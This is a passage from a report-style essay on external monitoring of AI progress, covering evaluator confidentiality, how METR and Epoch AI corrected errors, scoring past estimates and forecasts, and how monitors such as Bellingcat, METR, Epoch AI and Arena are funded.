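Evaluators need confidentiality too. To test a closed model, an outsider has to send the test questions to the company's computers, and the questions could end up in training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this the problem of mutual privacy, because the company also wants to protect its model from the evaluator.

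A contract can forbid the company from keeping or studying the test questions, but the evaluator can't easily check that it complied. A secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor, can run the model on the test while hiding each side's data from the other. Evaluators can also retire each secret question after one use, which is safe but expensive because experts have to keep writing new ones.

Embedded assessors see far more of the company, but when they work on its hardware, the company controls the machines on which they design their tests. A sensible precaution is to write the most sensitive questions elsewhere, record a hash of them to prove that nobody changed them later to suit the result, and bring them in only when the test begins.

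## Correcting errors and scoring past estimates

Readers who can't see a monitor's evidence can still check how it handled its mistakes and how close its past estimates came to ground truth, meaning later and better information about the same thing. Both checks require people to be able to find the old estimates.

### What a good correction contains

A good correction is visible and dated. It shows the old value beside the new one, explains the cause, and updates any conclusions that relied on the old value. Readers need to know the cause so they can judge which other figures to doubt. A typing error affects one number, while an error in shared code can affect every number the code produced. OpenAI's edits to its GPT-6 Astra announcement were poor corrections by this standard, since readers had to find the old figures in the Internet Archive.

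Newspapers have the most experience of correcting errors. The *New York Times*'s written standards commit it to correcting every factual error, however small. Mistakes of emphasis are harder to correct. On 17 October 2023, the paper's first headlines about the Al-Ahli hospital explosion in Gaza attributed it to an Israeli strike, citing Palestinian officials. The paper acknowledged in an editors' note on 23 October that its early coverage had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas and had not made clear that nobody could yet verify them. The note was visible and dated, and it explained openly what had gone wrong, but it came six days after the headlines.

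METR keeps a dated log of changes to its time horizons and still shows its original series, from March 2025, beside the current one. Its page has a policy on when to publish an estimate but none on how to correct one.

Epoch AI has several good habits for handling errors. It asks readers of its database of large-scale models to email it about mistakes, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions a new initiative to audit benchmarks. When Epoch repaired the FrontierMath problems, it gave the new set a version number so that old and new scores stay distinct. However, according to its posts on Backlist, it first published new scores for only a selection of notable models. For a time, anyone comparing a rescored model with one not yet rescored had to use the faulty old set or mix scores from the two.

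A smaller correction by Epoch AI shows how easily a conclusion can be left unchanged when a result is updated. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with results. After publication, Epoch changed the result for OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent, and disclosed this in a bracketed note that keeps the old value but has no date. The forecast was 60 per cent, so the change doubled the error from about 6 points to nearly 13, but the text below the table still calls the forecast "fairly close".

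Informal commentators mostly follow their own habits for corrections. *My picture of the present in AI*, a long list of one writer's beliefs about the field, came out just before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. The writer left the post unchanged and pointed readers to later updates elsewhere. That makes sense for a dated statement of opinion, because anyone can still score what the writer believed at the time, but it would be a bad choice for a database, where people expect the current value.

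### METR's regularisation mistake

To estimate a time horizon, METR's program was supposed to fit the curve that made a model's observed results most probable. METR explains that until 3 March 2026, the program instead looked for the curve that maximised

C × (fit to the results) − β²

Here β is the steepness of the curve, and *C*, which METR had set to 10, sets the weight of the results relative to the penalty on steepness. Statisticians use such a penalty, called regularisation, to avoid fitting a curve too closely to scarce data, but METR had no good reason to flatten its curves.

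The penalty made every curve a little too shallow, which made the estimated horizons too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the results determine the upper part of its curve. From there, a shallower curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80 per cent of four-hour tasks. With a β of 0.8 and logarithms to base 2, the curve falls to 50 per cent after task length doubles another 1.73 times, which puts the model's horizon at 13.3 hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.7, the fall takes 1.98 doublings and the horizon is 15.8 hours. Removing the penalty would therefore cut the horizon by 16 per cent, even though the test results were the same.

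METR's actual correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. On 20 February, METR had announced a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to 98 hours. The corrected figure was 12 hours, or 17 per cent less. METR fixed the error by raising *C* to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it too weak to noticeably affect the estimates.

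METR first disclosed the mistake in a one-line log entry for 3 March: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." Later that month it published a long post with the formula and a chart of every model's horizon before and after the correction. METR didn't explain in the post who noticed the mistake or how. Because METR publishes its analysis code, an outsider could have found the error there, which would be evidence that open code works as a check, but the credit may instead belong to METR's internal review.

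The log entry could have been much more helpful without becoming long:

> On 3 March 2026, the 50 per cent horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was revised from 14.5 hours to about 12 hours because a penalty in the fitting program had made the curves too flat. Estimates for other recent models fall by up to 20 per cent, and those for older models change less. Trend estimates from before this date use the old values.

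The last sentence of this version covers claims that depend on the corrected figures, such as the doubling time. In January, METR estimated that horizons were doubling every 131 days. If the newest model's horizon fell by 20 per cent and the first GPT-4's stayed the same, the growth between them, eight doublings, would shrink by about a third of a doubling. The doubling time would rise to roughly 136 days, well inside METR's interval of 107 to 161. The mistake therefore mattered for anyone who quoted a particular model's horizon but barely affected the trend.

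The 14.5-hour figure had spread through news reports and social media posts for 11 days before the correction. Cotra, who works at METR, used the corrected 12 hours in a post on 5 March, but METR's log can't alert people elsewhere who copied the old number. A reader who finds 14.5 hours in a February article has to check METR's page to learn that the figure changed, unless the outlet added a note. Whether an outlet did so depends largely on chance, but monitors could make such notes more likely by writing directly to the journalists who used a figure.

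After finding one mistake, METR looked for others by fitting Opus 4.6's results with about ten other kinds of curve. The 50 per cent horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and the 80 per cent horizon by a factor of 2. The method that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same steepness for every model's curve, and it gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours. Switching to another defensible method would therefore have changed the estimate more than the mistake did.

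Most of the alternatives also lowered the horizons of recent models. Counting every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task cut them by 10 to 15 per cent. The human times are noisy too. METR reckons that 80 per cent of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of its expert estimates within a factor of 4. Nearly all these variations stay inside the published intervals, as METR stresses, but that is weak reassurance when an interval is as wide as 5.3 to 66 hours.

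### Scoring estimates of the US nuclear stockpile

People can correct only the mistakes they have found, but scoring old estimates against ground truth can reveal errors that nobody suspected. Nuclear analysts can score their estimates of the US stockpile because the US government sometimes discloses how many warheads it has.

In February 2009 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists and Robert Norris estimated that the US nuclear stockpile contained 5,200 warheads, using budget documents, treaty data, official hints and declassified records. On 3 May 2010 the Pentagon announced that the stockpile had contained 5,113 warheads on 30 September 2009. The estimate was 87 warheads, or 1.7 per cent, above that figure, but it was made about seven months before the September count, when the stockpile was probably larger. The Pentagon also released totals for earlier years, including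 5,273 for September 2008. If the decline was steady, the true number in February 2009 was about 5,213, and the estimate was about 13 warheads too low.

Other years were less flattering. The table compares five of their team's estimates with the nearest official count.

| Estimate published | Estimate | Official count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | Nearly 10,000 | 8,360 (September 2005) | About +19% |
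| February 2009 | 5,200 | 5,113 (September 2009) | +1.7% |
| January 2017 | 4,480 | 4,018 (September 2016) | +11.5% |
| January 2021 | 3,800 | 3,750 (September 2020) | +1.3% |
| May 2024 | 3,708 | 3,748 (September 2023) | −1.1% |

Both large errors arose because the government had removed many warheads from the stockpile without announcing it. The stockpile fell by almost 1,500 warheads in the year to September 2004 and by 553 in the year to September 2016. Part of the 2006 gap may also come from different definitions, since the estimate included some warheads awaiting dismantlement and the official count leaves out retired ones.

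These scores somewhat exaggerate how well analysts do without official help. After 2010 they could start from the last disclosed total and adjust it for a few years of change, so the small errors in 2021 and 2024 are less impressive than the small error in 2009. Even in 2009 they had declassified totals up to 1961 and public statements about how deeply President Bush had cut the stockpile. The government can also stop disclosing totals, as the first Trump administration did when it refused to release the figures for 2018 and 2019. Analysts had to wait until October 2021 for them.

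Estimates of a stockpile are reliable when it changes slowly, but not when its owner makes a sudden secret change. Such changes are normal in AI, where a company can revise its training methods or stop a run without any visible sign.

### Anthropic's statement about training compute

On 4 December 2026, AI monitors got a rare chance to check their estimates against a developer's own figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in reply to a similar release by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*,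 Anthropic added that many of the models used considerably less, and that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training.

The statement is harder to use for scoring estimates than the Pentagon's figure of 5,113, because it gives only an upper limit and covers "most" models without naming them. Only estimates above the limit can be shown to be wrong, so an analyst who guessed 9 × 10^25 for a model that used 2 × 10^25 would pass.

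Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commentator who publishes detailed calculations of training runs, had guessed that the models in the Opus 4 series used 3 × 10^26 operations. That was probably too high, by a factor of at least three if Anthropic's limit applies to those models. Within hours of backslashN's post, Nesov replied with his old guess, a list of the assumptions that might have been wrong, and a new estimate of about half as many chips. This correction is better than many that organisations publish.

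The number format was one of the assumptions. Chips run at least about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so the same chips working for the same time can perform very different numbers of operations. Anthropic's limit doesn't specify the format, as Nesov points out, which makes any comparison more uncertain.

Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic's models were more accurate, or at least not clearly wrong. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, and Claude Sonnet 4 at 5 × 10^25. Kaplan's statement about 2026 doesn't cover these models, which came out in 2025, but it suggests that the Opus 4 estimate may be too high, because Anthropic's later models were generally more capable and most stayed under the limit.

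Epoch labels both estimates "Speculative", which in its database means accurate to within a factor of 30 in either direction. For Opus 4, that is a range of 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^27. Epoch is honest about its uncertainty, but hardly any disclosure could prove such an estimate wrong, so Epoch gets little credit if it holds up. Epoch's narrower range is better to score.

Estimates for the largest models have not yet been scored. One estimate on the LessWrong page of *My picture of the present in AI* put Mythos at about 10^27 operations, based on 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40 per cent utilisation. Nesov thinks Mythos and the related Fable models could still be above 10^26 operations, because Kaplan wrote about most models, not all of them.

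Outsiders had an earlier warning that they were guessing too high. In early 2025 the business professor Ethan Mollick put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the 10^26 class. Anthropic then told him that the model was not that large and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note he added, which Willison (2025) quotes.

The estimates were probably high partly because analysts infer a model's compute from its ability, which can mislead them when training methods improve. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Three successive Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index because of better reinforcement learning. An outsider who saw only the rising scores could easily have inferred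 much larger training runs.

Anthropic's disclosure is not perfect ground truth either. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure, and the company has an interest in whether a model falls above or below 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53. But the Pentagon's count also came from the party with the secret. Both disclosures deserve some suspicion, but they are much more reliable than an outside estimate because the discloser knows the true number.

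### Errors about the future

Estimates of warheads and training compute are about things that already exist. A forecast can be wrong even if its author knew the present perfectly, so forecasts need to be scored separately from these estimates.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including some of his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

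In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 per cent at the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasters expected. The best score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd also forecast 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, for the end of 2026, but models reached 53 per cent a year early. Most forecasters expected METR's 80 per cent horizon to be three hours at the end of 2026, but a model passed that in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seemed on track.

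When Todd made the forecast, about a third of the FrontierMath problems had fatal errors, so no model could have scored 94 per cent by solving them correctly. The September figure must come from the corrected set, and part of the rise is due to Epoch's repairs. Even so, the forecast had failed on the old set by the end of 2025.

Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in that scenario.

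The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey answered by more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, 28 years before that date, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had estimated a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a famous problem by the end of 2027.

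Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, so they did not underestimate everything. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Cotra reviewed a forecast seven weeks after making it. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than 40. The best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours. After Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

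METR's November results suggest a horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. Cotra's January median was too low by a factor of about 1.7, and the horizon reached the top of her likely range more than a month before the end of the year. The March guess could be slightly too high. If a model released in early September had a horizon of 40 hours and the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best model at the end of December would have a horizon of about 85 hours.

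Cotra's forecast also had a problem that warhead estimates don't have. Nearly all of her January range was above 16 hours, where METR later judged its tasks too easy to give reliable results. METR had to build new tasks before anyone could score the forecast, and these differ from the ones she had in mind.

Todd and Cotra explain their errors in almost the same way. In early 2025 it was unclear whether faster recent progress would last or give way to the slower long-run trend, and Todd often forecast a point halfway between the two. Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised the estimate to 24, but the faster trend continued. Todd also says he misread benchmark scores. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent is about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, so slow early gains can be a sign of fast later ones.

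The general verdict still depends on which forecasts people score. In the survey that Epoch scored, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Those forecasters knew that OpenAI had announced a score of about 25 per cent for o3. Todd's panel made its lower forecasts after Epoch had measured the public version of o3 at only 10 per cent, which may have made the panel too cautious. The survey that Epoch scored did underestimate Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 62 per cent and the result was 82.

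People had disagreed in the same way about earlier progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 32 milestones from a survey of 352 AI experts and concluded that the experts had got the pace "just right". Planned Obsolescence found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Someone choosing forecasts after the event can find support for either view, so scores are fairest when they are based on a list of questions that forecasters settled in advance.

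Outsiders thus overestimated how much compute went into Anthropic's models and underestimated how capable AI would become. Both errors may come from underestimating how much algorithms have improved, which Kaplan considers the source of most of the recent growth in capabilities. Someone who makes that mistake will assume that an existing model took more compute than it did, and will expect future models to be less capable than they turn out to be.

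### A scorecard for monitoring claims

The ratings below reflect how large past errors were and how often anyone could have discovered them. A type of claim that nobody can check doesn't get a good rating just because it has no known errors.

| Kind of claim | When ground truth arrives | Past errors | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the US nuclear stockpile (for comparison) | Every few years, at the government's choice | 1–2% in most of the years compared, 11–19% after unannounced cuts | High |
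| Company's score for a released model | Within weeks, if someone reruns the test | Under 3 points on GPQA Diamond, but about 15 for o3 on FrontierMath | Moderate before a rerun, high after |
| Existence of an unreleased model | Within months, if the company confirms it | Few in well-known cases, but nobody counts the rumours that fade | Moderate |
| Release date | On the day | About two months for GPT-4.5; GPT-6.1 Astra never came out | Low |
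| Time horizon of one model | Never directly, though better tasks and methods revise it | Up to 20% from the fitting mistake, over 50% from new tasks | Low for the newest models |
| Doubling time of horizons | Gradually, as new results extend or break the trend | 165 days became 131 with new tasks | Moderate |
| Power of a data centre | Sometimes, from permits or company figures | Usually within a factor of 1.4, by Epoch's own reckoning | Moderate |
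| Training compute of a closed model | Rarely, and often only as a limit | Probably threefold or more for one informal estimate | Low |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Rarely, through a disclosure or a redacted report | Unknown | No basis for a rating |
| Capabilities one or two years ahead | On the date, if the test still works | 32% forecast and 94% reached; 24 hours forecast and about 40 reached | Low, and usually too low |

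## Paying for monitoring without losing independence

A monitor needs years of funding to build a record that readers can score. The funder may want a particular result or may stop paying. The useful questions are therefore who pays, what they could influence, what happens if they leave, and how much of the arrangement the public can see. An organisation can do well on one of these and badly on another. A volunteer group, for example, has no funder to please, but its members get tired and its work is hard to sustain.

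### Bellingcat's accounts and gift rules

Bellingcat's *Consolidated Annual Accounts 2024* (2025) show income of €10.66 million, up from €4.46 million the year before.

| Source | 2024 income | Share |
|---|---|---|
| StartSmall, the foundation of Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey | €4.80m | 45% |
| Thirteen anonymous grants from nonprofits | €1.86m | 17% |
| Other foundations, nonprofits and awards | €1.64m | 15% |
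| Dutch and Swedish postcode lotteries | €0.71m | 7% |
| Individuals | €0.55m | 5% |
| Workshops and talks | €0.54m | 5% |
| Companies | €0.31m | 3% |
| Films and books | €0.18m | 2% |
| European Union | €0.06m | 1% |

One donor gave nearly half of Bellingcat's income, but the rest, €5.85 million, was enough to cover the €5.04 million it spent that year. Most of the total surplus went into a reserve, which grew from €1.6 million to €7.3 million. Bellingcat aims to hold one year's operating costs, about €5.35 million, in case donors leave or someone sues. A donor has less leverage over money already in the bank than over a grant that comes up for renewal every year.

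Bellingcat's *Fundraising & Gift Acceptance* (2025) sets out what it will take:

- nothing from national governments, political parties or politicians, although bodies such as the European Commission may fund specific projects
- no more than 15 per cent of the annual budget from one funder
- no more than half of the budget from funders whose names it keeps from the public
- nothing from a company that is a focus of its investigations, or from that company's direct competitors
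- a background check on anyone who gives more than €5,000, and a board decision on gifts above €100,000

These rules date from February 2025, after the StartSmall gift, whose share of that year's income was three times the new cap. They are stricter about government funding than Bellingcat's *Fundraising Policy* (2022), which allowed government contributions on certain terms.

Bellingcat publishes detailed accounts but doesn't name all its donors. Many of them asked for anonymity after Russia declared it an "undesirable organisation" in 2022, which exposes its funders to prosecution there. Unnamed foundations, nonprofits and companies gave about €3 million in 2024, or 28 per cent of its income. Bellingcat and its auditors know who these donors are, but readers have to trust the auditors. AI monitors seldom have such a strong reason to hide a donor.

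Gifts of services are harder to judge than gifts of money. Bellingcat's *2024 Annual Report* lists the satellite company Planet as an in-kind donor. Bellingcat says it can't estimate what such gifts are worth and leaves nearly all of them out of its accounts. Planet's 2026 restrictions on images of Iran show that a supplier can cut off a service when investigators most need it, however much money they have.

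Reserves have mattered more since the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025. Bellingcat took no money from USAID, but its founder, Eliot Higgins, says in PIJI's *How Bellingcat champions open-source investigations* (2026) that the cuts hurt "the whole funding ecosystem". This is presumably because groups that lost grants then competed for the same foundations' money. Higgins says the reserve helped Bellingcat survive longer than many others. He also says that workshops, small donations and subscriptions bring in up to 45 per cent of income. The 2024 accounts show only 10 per cent, or 19 per cent excluding StartSmall, so he may be describing a later year with fewer grants.

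Other investigative newsrooms have quite different mixes of funding. Grants supplied €2.50 million of Lighthouse Reports' €2.53 million income, according to its *Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). The French outlet Disclose gets nearly 80 per cent of its income from individual donors and refuses public money, but it has only five permanent employees. Thousands of small donors are very unlikely to agree on what they want suppressed, but they are also unlikely to pay for a team of machine learning engineers.

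### Oryx and Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab

Two Dutch analysts, Stijn Mitzer and Joost Oliemans, founded the blog Oryx, which became a standard source on the war in Ukraine by listing only equipment losses that a photograph or video confirmed. Volunteers did the work in their spare time, so no funder could influence the count. In June 2023 Mitzer announced that the blog would stop that October. Jakub Janovsky and other volunteers were able to keep the list going because the method was simple and the evidence was public. An AI monitor that depends on one person's enthusiasm could survive in the same way if it publishes its code and data, but volunteers can't easily take over a contract for access to unreleased models.

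Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab had the opposite problem. It traced children whom Russia had taken from Ukraine, using satellite images, Russian adoption records and other sources. The US State Department had paid for the work since 2022 through the Conflict Observatory, a programme that began with $6 million. In early 2025 the Trump administration ended the funding. Members of Congress warned in March that the researchers had lost access to their database and that someone might have deleted it. The State Department said the data were safe with a contractor, and restored the funding for a few weeks so that the lab could pass its evidence to Europol, the EU's police agency.

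Private donations kept the lab open, and in September 2025 it identified 210 places to which Russia had taken Ukrainian children. The lab had lost its funding because the funder's priorities changed, though nobody had shown that the lab's findings were wrong. It also nearly lost its past work, because the funder's contractor held the archive. A monitor can cheaply protect its past work by keeping its own copy of everything.

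### METR and AVERI: no company money, but free access

METR has quickly become one of the best-funded AI monitors. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors convened by the TED conference organisation, raised about $38 million for METR and the research institute RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of METR's three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. METR then raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, nearly five times that total.

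Much of the cost of monitoring is staff. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete for researchers with AI companies that offer "skyrocketing" pay. She also describes an earlier rule that let METR take donations from individual employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs.

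METR's donors include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. METR names many donors but, unlike Epoch AI, doesn't publish a list of what each gave. It has promised to disclose in its reports on companies any conflict of interest it couldn't remove.

AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing nonprofit, is smaller. AllMind AI's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, a summary of a *Fortune* story, reports that it had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million target when it launched in January 2026. The full $13 million would fund 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year including all other costs. Its donors included Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance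 business that could gain if audits became normal.

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts free usage credits from six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. In August 2026 it tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on questions that Google couldn't see. Brundage said AVERI had taken no compensation for the work. Working unpaid removed one reason to flatter Google, but AVERI gave Google its results in confidence and published no safety score, so outsiders can't tell whether the report was flattering.

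Barnes counts free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. A company that dislikes a report can make the next one more expensive by withdrawing free credits. For released models, donors can solve this by paying for access. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing. Testing one model on the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős costs $20,400 at the full budget of $300 per problem, so the grant would cover 29 such tests at list price.

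Unreleased models aren't sold publicly, so even a monitor with $71 million needs the company's permission to test one. A monitor that refuses money from AI companies can more easily criticize them without fearing for its payroll, but it still has to fear losing access. That fear is probably the stronger pressure on a well-funded monitor.

### Epoch AI's donors and clients

Epoch AI takes both grants and commissions. Its *Our Funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, nearly always with the amount. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That total is about 96 per cent, by value, of the listed donations that have an amount. Under Bellingcat's 15 per cent rule, Epoch would have to find at least six more donors of similar size or shrink drastically.

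Coefficient Giving doesn't build AI models, but its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000 in 2025, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. None of this shows that anyone has pressured Epoch, but philanthropic funders can still have interests in AI, partly because many of the people rich enough and interested enough to fund this work made their money in technology.

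Epoch has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as for government bodies and investment firms such as Bridgewater. It discloses the subject and year of each engagement but not the fee. It considers whether it will have full editorial independence and whether the work will become public when choosing clients. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise companies.

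Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that the gains would give it more money if AI advances quickly, which is when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but Epoch also publishes estimates of how many chips companies have bought, which can interest investors in the same market. Investing in a broad fund instead, or banning trades shortly before publication, would remove most of the suspicion of a conflict of interest while keeping most of the hedge.

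### The FrontierMath disclosure

Epoch's most serious funding controversy concerned FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. The paper that introduced the set in November 2024 did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's record score, a new version acknowledged OpenAI's support.

Few people noticed the connection until January 2025, when a LessWrong user called Meemi pointed it out and wrote that many of the mathematicians who had supplied problems hadn't known about it. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, then reported that six contributors confirmed to her that they hadn't known OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Most of the six weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

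Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. The contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, and its agreement not to train models on them was only verbal.

Later that month Epoch published a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions, to allow tests of OpenAI's models against answers the company had never seen. That set was not ready when OpenAI announced its 25 per cent score.

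There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought at the time that the score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. The much lower score Epoch later measured for the public o3 has other likely explanations. But a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it. OpenAI could have learned which branches of mathematics come up, adjusted its scaffold to suit them, and announced a result only once it was good, options that Google and Anthropic didn't have.

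The secrecy did more harm than the payment. If Epoch had named its sponsor in November, readers could have discounted OpenAI's score from the start and mathematicians could have decided whether to contribute. Epoch promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and data access at the outset. It now commits to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and it states in its articles on FrontierMath which problems OpenAI has seen.

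OpenAI is still a client of Epoch, which lists two pieces of work for it in 2026. One is a "FrontierMath Data Audit", and Epoch corrected the faulty problems that same year. It is uncomfortable that a company is involved in repairing a benchmark used to test its own models. But OpenAI owns most of the problems, and other developers benefit from a correct answer key as much as OpenAI does.

Bellingcat's rule against taking money from the companies it investigates would have prohibited the original deal. It might also have prevented the benchmark from being made, since experts had to write hundreds of new problems and few donors were paying for such work in 2024. Donors have since shown more interest. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, paid for a pilot of another set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in December 2025.

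### Monitors that are businesses

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company with investors. Under its old name, LMArena, it raised $100 million in May 2025 in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the university's investment office. It raised another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and by December 2025 those sales were running at about $30 million a year.

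Arena's customers therefore include companies that it ranks, and Andreessen Horowitz also owns shares in OpenAI. A visitor can't see whether a paying company gets any advantage. Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, when Arena did not yet sell evaluations, so such a problem can arise without payment. But Arena would now be turning away business if it discouraged private testing.

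Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to companies that are choosing a model, and private tests to companies that build them. Its founders say nobody can pay for a place on the public website. They also describe a "mystery shopper" policy, in which staff open accounts without identifying themselves and check that a provider serves everyone the same model. Any monitor could copy this policy at very little cost. The company's early backers were Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both joined Meta in 2025. Disclosures need dates because an investor's interests can change after the investment.

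SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions, data and consulting to customers including investors and technology companies. As a private business, it doesn't have to publish accounts. Its customers have a strong interest in accuracy, since a fund that trades on a wrong estimate of chip production loses money. In this respect, subscribers may be better funders than donors, who rarely find out whether a figure was right. But subscribers pay to know before everyone else, so the public gets the best figures late or not at all.

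| Organisation | Main payers | What a payer could influence | If the payer leaves | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellingcat | Foundations, lotteries, individuals | Choice of topics | More than a year of reserves at the end of 2024 | Audited accounts, with some donors unnamed |
| Oryx | Volunteers, with their time | Very little | Others must take over | The whole list and its evidence |
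| Yale's lab, to 2025 | US State Department | Which abuses it studied, and who held the data | It nearly closed | The funder's identity |
| METR | Donors, plus free model access | Donors: priorities. Companies: access | Large commitments, but no substitute for access | Many donors, without a full list of amounts |
| AVERI | Donors, plus free credits | As for METR | It was still raising its first two years' budget at launch | Policy and names of credit donors |
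| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving, plus clients | Choice of research, and access to test problems | Most of its grant income would go | Grant amounts, but not clients' fees |
| Arena | Investors and AI companies | Testing rules and products | It would lose sales to companies it ranks | Funding rounds |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscribers and AI companies | Choice of tests | Income from private testing would fall | Methods, but not clients' fees |
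| SemiAnalysis | Investors and technology companies | What stays behind the paywall | Other subscribers remain | Some research |

### Bets that settle on a monitor's figures

People who don't pay a monitor can also gain from its results. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, publishes a daily map of the front in Ukraine, and the betting site Polymarket used it to settle bets on whether Russia would capture particular towns. One market, on Myrnohrad in eastern Ukraine, depended on whether the map showed a certain road junction under Russian control by 15 November 2025. Its trading volume exceeded $1 million.

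That night someone changed the map to show a Russian advance over the junction. The market paid out to those who had bet on Russia, and the change then disappeared. The institute called the edit unauthorised, apologised, and said it had removed the edit before the next day's work began. It added that it had never agreed to the use of its maps for betting and strongly objected to the practice. It has not publicly established a motive, but the timing makes betting an obvious possibility. Even an organisation whose donors have no conflicts of interest can employ someone with editing access and a reason to misuse it.

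AI monitors are in the same position. In 2025, Polymarket and its rival Kalshi both ran regular markets on which company had the best AI model and settled them using LMArena's text leaderboard. Polymarket has also taken bets on FrontierMath scores. Bets like these pay all or nothing, so when the top two models are seven points apart, as in November 2026, a small shift in the ratings can decide who gets paid if the models belong to different companies.

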